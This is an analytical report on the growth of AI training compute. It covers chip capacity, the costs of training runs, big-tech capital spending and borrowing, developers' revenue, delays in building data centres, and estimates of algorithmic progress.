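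The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Google and Meta are hard to estimate for a different reason: both own far more chips than their AI labs use, and neither publishes its lab's share.

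OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, faster than the world's. In a hypothetical example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five, so they could not outgrow the world's total indefinitely.

### What the chips do all day

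A developer uses most of its computing for work other than training its next model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, of which $1.8 billion went to inference (running finished models for users) and $5 billion to research and development. The final training runs of the models it released cost about $480 million, or 7% of the total. The rest of the research budget paid for experiments, synthetic data (training text written by other models) and models that OpenAI never released.

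In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the compute of each released model and converted it into dollars, assuming 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

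| Developer | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because a single video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost. The shares are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the useful arithmetic than of the money, because experiments tend to use chips less fully.

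The split of computing between research and customers changes considerably from year to year. At OpenAI, research took nearly three-quarters in 2024 and roughly half in 2025. At Anthropic, by contrast, serving paying customers took at most 27% of computing costs in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The company runs all of this on one shared pool of chips and doesn't disclose how much final runs take.

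The share for training could rise. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the next few years, a leading company still devotes only about 20% of its computing to training runs. Another 35% goes to experiments and 20% to synthetic data.

### Why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 1e27 FLOP on that trend. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch's figures for the GPT-4.5 run are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which implies between 1.2e26 and 5.7e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

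Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. In late 2024 they found that with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, they could get the same performance from a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could match one that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

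OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time. It would have needed more high-quality training problems and more experiments, each slower on a large model. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's weakness there as a disaster. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. These explanations are inferred from outside OpenAI, but they fit its spending on research computing, which was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

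The saving can't be repeated for long. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. In the illustration above, post-training would grow from $2 million to $20 million in that time, matching the cost of pretraining, and any further increase would add substantially to the total. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but outsiders can't check the forecast without an estimate of the models' training compute.

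Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or about one the size of Grok 4's. A forecaster who assumed that the largest run would use all of the largest cluster's capacity would have been badly wrong about 2025.

OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025 could have performed 5.4e27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A better estimate of how much computing it used for final runs starts from its average capacity during the year, about 900,000 H100-equivalents. If half of that went to research and a tenth of the research to final runs, as in 2024, 45,000 H100-equivalents were working on final runs all year. At the same utilisation, they would have performed 6e26 FLOP across all of the year's models. This is about a tenth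 of the first figure, a gap similar to the one Pilz and colleagues found between the largest machines and the largest runs.

A compute forecast also depends on whether it covers the largest run or the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. A regulator counting models above a compute threshold needs the trend in large runs, but someone predicting how much compute the leading product will use may need a much lower figure.

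Managers decide what share of a company's chips a run gets, so that share can rise or fall within months. If OpenAI had put half of its end-of-2025 capacity into one 90-day run, the run would have used 2.7e27 FLOP, more than five times the training compute of Grok 4, without any new chips. A forecast should use a run's usual share of capacity for its central case and include a jump of this kind in its upper range.

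## Spending and how fast it turns into working chips

Once a developer has given a training run all the chips it can spare, it has to buy or rent more to make the run larger. The maximum size of a run then depends on how fast spending grows and how long it takes to turn that money into working chips.

### The price of a run, a cluster and a year

News about AI spending mixes three different sums. The smallest is the amortised cost of one training run. The purchase price of a cluster is usually ten to a hundred times higher. A company's yearly capital expenditure is larger still, because it covers every long-lived asset the company buys, including buildings and power equipment.

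Cottier and colleagues turn the price of a cluster into the cost of a run by estimating how much value the hardware loses in the meantime. They assume that better chips keep reducing the value of older ones by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth 72% of its price after one year. For a run of a few months, this gives approximately

Cost of run = value of cluster at the start × length of run in years × 0.32

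The 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10, and electricity is a separate cost. At that rate, a new $800 million cluster would have lost about 8% of its value, or $62 million, during GPT-4's 88-day (0.24-year) run. The paper's estimate is only $40 million, even including electricity. The lower figure makes sense if the chips were about 20 months old when the run began and had already lost two-fifths of their value.

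The same method works for a current site, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI puts its cost at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents. About 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). If the share is the same at New Carlisle, the hardware there cost $23 billion, and a 90-day run on all of it would account for 7.9% of that cost.

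| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026 | $220 billion |
| Cost of the New Carlisle site | $35 billion |
| One 90-day run on the whole site, before electricity | $1.8 billion |

At 40% utilisation the run would perform 2.2e27 FLOP, or 1.2e18 FLOP per dollar. That is close to the 1e18 per dollar implied by Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4 cost $500 million. Anthropic would pay more than $1.8 billion, because it rents the site and Amazon needs to make a profit.

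### Is the cost of a run growing 2.4-fold or 3.5-fold a year?

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at its release. The amortised cost of training grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost they had to estimate indirectly, raised the rate to about threefold. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, assuming 2.4-fold annual growth from GPT-4.

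These figures cover only the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for all of GPT-4's experiments and training cost $90 million, more than twice the cost of the final run. Staff pay, including shares, made up 29–49% of the total development cost of the four models they studied most closely.

Epoch AI's dashboard now shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, but gives no method. The figure most likely covers frontier language models since 2020, which have grown faster than the wider group. Epoch may have calculated it by dividing fivefold yearly growth in compute by a 1.4-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar, which gives about 3.6.

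Epoch's estimates for individual models suggest that costs grow at a rate between 2.4-fold and 3.5-fold a year. GPT-3 cost about $2 million in May 2020, GPT-4 $40 million in March 2023 and Grok 4 $500 million in July 2025. That is growth of about 2.9-fold a year over the first interval and 3.0-fold over the second, so threefold is a sensible central rate for the largest language models. Starting from Grok 4, threefold growth gives $2.5 billion in January 2027, compared with $1.8 billion at the low rate and $3.2 billion at the high rate. By January 2030, the low and high rates would give $25 billion and $137 billion.

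Epoch's public list of training costs probably misses some expensive runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, but the most expensive 2024 model on the list, Llama 3.1 405B, cost $50 million. Amodei may have been counting more than a final run, but the list has no cost figure for most closed models.

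### What the largest buyers spent in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI hardware. Fitzgerald compiled their capital expenditure from company reports. The free cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure.

| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September | Guidance for 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September |
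|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | −$26 billion |

The total for the quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. It includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51 billion of the company's figure.

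Microsoft's $170 billion spending guidance fits calendar 2026 much better than the fiscal year ending in June 2027, the period given in 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Microsoft spent $45 billion in the first quarter of that fiscal year and expects to spend more than $50 billion in the second. A $170 billion total would leave less than $75 billion for the last two quarters combined, but the company expects spending to accelerate in those quarters.

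For 2027, the companies have mostly given no spending figures. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts to expect "meaningfully more", according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Alphabet will reportedly spend over $300 billion, but its finance chief promised only a significant increase.

Analysts' forecasts for 2027 are more specific:

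- Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion.
- Bank of America expects up to $1.16 trillion from the big cloud companies, with free cash flow of around −$163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).
- TrendForce expects over $1.5 trillion from nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That would be 60% more than in 2026.

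Even the higher forecasts imply that spending will grow more slowly than the 84% recorded in the latest quarter. If spending grows 40–60% in 2027 and computing per dollar improves by 30%, purchases of new computing power will grow 1.8- to 2.1-fold that year, compared with the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch has measured since 2024.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is an exception. It plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, mostly for the Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites a Financial Times report.

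### Growth on borrowed money

Until recently, the big cloud companies could pay for new data centres out of their earnings. Over the past twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at these four and Oracle would exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter, and for the four it did. Credit analysts at S&P expect free cash flow at six large companies to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 王.

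Bonds fill much of the gap. The four companies and Oracle had sold more than $370 billion of them by 4 November 2026, about a fifth of that year's US investment-grade bond sales, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* (2026). Goldman Sachs forecasts that bonds will fund 35% of these companies' capital expenditure in 2027, about the same share as in 2026.

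Lenders have become warier. The extra yield they demand on highly rated technology bonds over government bonds rose from 0.76 percentage points at the end of 2025 to 1.08, according to newmoney's *Νέος πυρετός δανεισμού από τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς για την AI* (2026). S&P has warned that it may lower Meta's credit rating within two years. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record in October.

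The higher bond yield hardly matters by itself, since an extra 0.32 percentage points on $370 billion is $1.2 billion a year. The amount of borrowing is more likely to limit spending. If bond sales grew 70% a year, as capital expenditure has recently, they would pass $1 trillion in 2028, more than half of what all highly rated US companies have borrowed so far this year. Investors who want to spread their risk would probably resist well before that.

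Shareholders can also object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after its results, their largest one-day fall ever, although its cloud revenue had doubled in a year. Weak advertising sales contributed, and a $5.2 billion EU fine had worsened its cash flow. Investors reacted much more favourably to Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow.

Companies can't easily cut back, because they have signed long contracts. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that hadn't started. Spending in 2027 is therefore fairly predictable, but if revenue falls short, the companies will still owe the money.

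### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the cloud companies are partly betting on these two customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares their revenue run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August, and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The figures aren't fully comparable because, for sales through cloud platforms, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

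Anthropic has since published accounts for its planned stock market listing. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The net loss of $104 billion over nine months mostly reflects changes in the book value of notes and other financial contracts, so it is a poor measure of the cost of running the business.

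Anthropic blamed the operating loss largely on $5 billion of computing that it had secured at short notice, at a much higher price than under multi-year contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the quarter, or 59% of revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in this spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is more than its August run rate.

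Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, under contracts that run until 2045. Spread evenly, that would be about $47 billion a year, not much more than it pays now, but the payments may well come sooner. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that the next couple of years could be difficult and that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending.

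### How much revenue the new chips need

Depreciation is the share of an asset's price that accountants assign to each year of its useful life. Alphabet depreciates servers over six years and data centres over seven to forty. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The table divides the $38 billion in Alphabet's proportions, depreciates the buildings over 20 years and charges interest at 5.8%, roughly the average yield on highly rated US company bonds.

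| Yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site | Servers last 6 years | Servers last 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of servers and networking | $4.1 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Operation | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Interest | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Total | $7.9 billion | $12.0 billion |

The servers' useful life matters most. A six-year life requires someone to keep paying to use the chips for that long, even if they are no longer competitive. Under Cottier and colleagues' assumption, a chip keeps 38% of its value after three years and 14% after six, so depreciating it over six years is defensible but puts too little of the cost in the early years.

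The four companies' spending in 2026, plus the $1 trillion forecast for 2027, would pay for about 45 such sites. If all of it went on AI, covering the costs would take roughly $360 billion a year in additional revenue, or $550 billion if servers last three years. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion in August. If those two companies had to bring in all the additional revenue, their run rate would have to grow about 4.4-fold, or 6.2-fold with three-year servers. Over two years, that is 2.1- to 2.5-fold growth a year.

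The two developers won't have to cover it alone, since the chips also serve advertising, other developers and ordinary cloud customers. But they also need money for staff and profit. This rough calculation suggests that their revenue has to at least double each year until 2028 to justify the current building programme.

### Whether revenue will keep up

So far their revenue has grown much faster than that. It tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but its revenue still rose 47%, equivalent to 4.6-fold a year. The company now has over 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950 a year ago.

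Computing power also seems scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate that demand for the tokens AI models produce is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows three- to fourfold. According to Epoch AI, hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, which would be odd if companies had built too much capacity.

The cloud companies' results also support this. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud together had $110 billion in revenue in the third quarter, $39 billion more than a year earlier. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the revenue includes rent from Anthropic and OpenAI, and would be lower if those two developers ran short of customers or investors. Some of Google Cloud's growth also came from selling TPUs, which brings in money once rather than every year.

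Sceptics can point to OpenAI, whose revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, then threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 surge could also be a single jump, which began when coding agents became good enough in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold in the second quarter and 1.5-fold in the third, which is consistent with this explanation. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding tools is close to saturation. Some revenue may also come from rivals that buy Claude's output to train their own models, and Anthropic is trying to stop them.

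The disagreement is mainly about whether each improvement in models will bring in new kinds of work. If it does, revenue can keep jumping. If customers have already found most of what they want to use AI for, growth will slow as the remaining firms adopt it. The shortage of computing makes a collapse in 2027 unlikely, but one quarter of slower growth is too little evidence to show what happens after that.

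### How large a share of the economy

Even if AI stays profitable, its share of the economy can't grow at this rate for long. Epoch AI estimates that total AI capital expenditure will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output, or 3% of US GDP. The table projects this spending forward at 70% growth a year, ignoring growth in the rest of the economy.

| Year | AI capital expenditure | Relative to US GDP in 2026 |
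|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 3% |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 5% |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 9% |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | 15% |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 25% |

By common estimates, US telecoms investment peaked at a little over 1% of GDP around 2000, and British railway building at about 7% of national income in the 1840s. AI spending has already passed the telecoms peak and would pass the railway peak in 2028. The AI figure includes spending outside the US, but correcting for this would delay passing the railway peak by only a year or so. Both earlier booms ended in a crash, though the railways and cables stayed in use.

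A $2.5 billion training run in early 2027 would equal only about 5% of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget, so the total budget is the tighter limit. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than most forecasts of what the big cloud companies will spend in total in 2027. Epoch AI similarly argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, fourfold yearly growth in their computing would require capital expenditure to more than double every year. It thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

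We can reasonably assume that the cost of the largest training run will triple each year until the end of 2027, because companies have already committed much of the money. Assuming the same growth beyond 2028 means assuming that AI revenue will keep growing faster than any industry of this size ever has.

### From money to working chips

Companies need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, so a company that starts one now will probably open it in late 2028. Companies install the chips near the end of construction. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and had cut that to weeks by the end of the year.

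Suppose a dollar takes six months on average to become working chips, longer if it is spent on buildings and less if it is spent on servers. If spending grows 84% a year, a forecaster who divides this quarter's spending by the cost per chip will overestimate the capacity now coming into use by about 36%.

Getting power can add further delay. Before connecting a data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, a utility has to check that its lines and power stations can supply it. The utility often has to build new ones, which can take longer than building the data centre. Some developers avoid the wait by running gas turbines on site, as xAI did in Memphis, or by dividing a cluster between several smaller sites.

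Microsoft spent $45 billion in its latest reported quarter, less than the roughly $50 billion it had planned, because construction delays meant that outside firms renting computing power to it delivered some of their capacity late. It expects part of that capacity in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, Microsoft has shifted its spending towards chips and other short-lived equipment, which starts earning money sooner. This equipment made up about 75% of the total, up from 50% a year earlier.

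Memory and advanced packaging are already scarce and new plants take years to build, which limits how many chips the money can buy. TrendForce forecasts that memory shipments will grow about as fast as spending in 2027. Because memory prices are also rising, some of the extra money would go towards higher prices per chip rather than more chips.

A developer that can't wait for new chips has to rent existing ones, which lets it grow within months but doesn't add to the world's supply. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If Colossus 1 accounted for the whole bill, each H100-equivalent would cost $5.70 an hour, about twice the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers. The real price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects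 a large premium.

In 2026, safety problems also held up training runs that had chips ready. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, and in late September it paused training of its latest models. At its 2026 budget, OpenAI spends about $1 billion a week on computing whether or not a run goes ahead, though it can use idle chips for other work.

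## Algorithmic progress and how to count it

A developer waiting for new chips can get more out of its existing ones by improving its training methods and data. Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to rise to match the new method's performance. If a model needs 8e24 FLOP to reach a certain test score with the old method and 2e24 FLOP with the new one, the gain is 4.

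The developer can now match its last model with a quarter of the compute. If it uses the full 8e24 FLOP again, it gets a better model, which the old method would have needed 3.2e25 FLOP to match, assuming the gain is the same at that size. The effective compute is then 3.2e25 FLOP, but the run still occupies the same chips for the same time and would fall below a regulatory threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Algorithmic progress should therefore be included in forecasts of what models can do, but not in forecasts of how large training runs can get.

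Some software improvements count towards other factors in the calculation. FlashAttention computes attention with less memory traffic, which saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, so it raises utilisation. Shorter number formats count as a hardware gain here.

### Early estimates for images and text

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published an influential estimate of algorithmic progress. They re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is a halving about every 16 months.

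Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that measured progress depends on the chosen performance target. An old model can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. But it might need enormously more compute to reach a hard target, so the newer methods seem responsible for nearly all of the improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a later estimate that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition performance halves every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

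For text, *Algorithmic progress in language models* used a regression instead of a single target. It starts from a known formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

Loss = E + a ÷ (parameters)^α + b ÷ (training tokens)^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the errors that come from having too few parameters and too little data. The regression then assumes that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

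- Effective parameters = parameters × e^(g × years)
- Effective tokens = tokens × e^(h × years)

Fitting this to past models gives g and h, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls at the rate g + h. If both rates were 0.5 per year, then after a year each parameter and each token would be as effective as 1.65 were at the start, and reaching the same loss would take 2.7 times less compute.

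In a regression on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The total saving was about 22,000-fold, or 14 to 15 halvings.

The regression assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In reality some are ahead, and if those developers also use unusually large or small amounts of compute, the regression can't separate the effect of their methods from the effect of their compute. Anson Ho, who led the study, later called this objection potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Parker Whitfill, who raised it, calculated that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval around the central estimate of roughly threefold a year has widened to between 1.5-fold and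 64-fold.

### Taking the improvements out again

Researchers can also test an improvement directly by training a model without it, a method called ablation. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or how the model tracks word order. Each improvement reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and most by much less.

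Gundlach's team then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced after 2017. Together, the changes they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. The combined saving is probably smaller because some improvements fix the same weakness, so the second adds less. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers can easily overestimate progress in the same way.

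Some changes were too hard to test, so the team took estimates from other research. Mixture-of-experts models contribute a factor of about 2, better datasets about 3 and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6. These bring the combined factor to roughly 76, about 1/290 of the 22,000 from the regression.

The team thinks this is because the ablations used very small models, and the most important improvements save more compute as models get larger. To test this, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and measured how quickly the avoidable part of the loss fell with compute. It scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs, so ten times the compute removes 19% of a Transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of an LSTM's.

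Because of this small difference, the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The factor by which an LSTM needs more compute to match a Transformer is proportional to the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39 (0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1). Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore raises this factor about 2.4-fold. The measured factor rises from 7.9 at about 1e15 FLOP to 29 at about 3e16 FLOP.

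The other improvement that depends on scale is a better balance between parameters and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most additional compute to add parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and data should grow equally fast. By the formulas in Gundlach's paper, a run of 1.3e22 FLOP would have about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, but 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under Chinchilla's. The formulas imply that switching to Chinchilla's rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at that size and about 46 at 1e25 FLOP. It is unclear how closely developers followed Kaplan's rule.

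Extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, which the paper takes as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains since 2012 are:

| Change | Gain | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

Measured in logarithms, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the regression's estimate of 22,000. Better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in the extrapolation could account for the difference.

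### Progress that comes from larger budgets

When an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. If a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer and never changes it while compute grows 4.1-fold a year, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that an estimate of algorithmic progress means little unless it names the older method used for comparison.

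Small developers' gains have been much smaller than the headline figures. At 1e16 FLOP, the paper estimates a total gain of around 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from doubling every two years for a decade. Someone who applies the 22,000-fold figure to a small run will greatly overestimate what the run can achieve.

The same effect complicates effective compute, C × A. If part of the measured growth in A happened because C was growing, a forecast can't treat the two factors as independent. A scenario in which compute stops growing but efficiency keeps improving at its historical rate would then include efficiency gains that depended on compute growth.

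The share of the past gain that came from larger budgets is very uncertain. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, so estimating the gain at 1.3e22 FLOP means extrapolating by about five powers of ten. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the loss measured at 1e16 FLOP fixed, gives totals ranging from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The paper's current total is 3,360-fold, but an earlier version put it at 6,930-fold.

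The comparison may also have been unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years finding the best settings for large Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. They long believed that Transformers needed a newer kind of optimiser, until careful tuning showed that an older one did almost as well. Better tuning might similarly narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers.

The paper treats the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 as independent of scale, because removing them changed the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Over five powers of ten, even this small difference would amount to a factor of about 1.7. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with size, but the total for 2023 is only a rough estimate.

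### Better data and distillation

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Some estimates suggest that methods become ten times more efficient each year, which would mean a gain of about a million times between the two models. Ho doubts that design changes alone could explain this, because the models' designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data explains much of the gain. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now filter them heavily, choose the mix of data carefully and add text written by other models.

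The DCLM dataset is claimed to make training ten times as efficient as earlier data did. But most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another, so data filtering alone seems unlikely to explain a million-fold gain.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can save much more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30-fold if only the small model's own training is counted. But training DistilBERT required BERT, and the two together took 1.03 times BERT's compute. Whether distillation counts as algorithmic progress therefore depends on whether the larger model already exists.

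### Catching up with a model or moving the frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier progress is how much better a model the leading developer could train with the same compute by improving its methods. Catch-up can be faster because followers can distil the leading model, read about its methods and know that its performance is possible, none of which helps the leader train something better than any existing model.

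Catch-up is also easier to measure. MIRI grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and noted each time a model reached a given score with less training compute than any before it. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and about 57-fold a year in a weighted average. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

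The results for individual score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, partly because the method converts changes over a few months into annual rates. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. That gap reflected a difference between two developers rather than a month of progress, but extending it over a year gives a gain of 5 to the power 12, or about 244 million.

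In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result, because both used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. When MIRI removed them, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The reader's other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and training compute understates the compute needed to get good answers from reasoning models. Even so, the reader predicted a 13-fold drop over the next year, close to MIRI's median.

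Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, came closer to measuring the frontier. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models and fitted the line

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. On average, k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Matching that rise with compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

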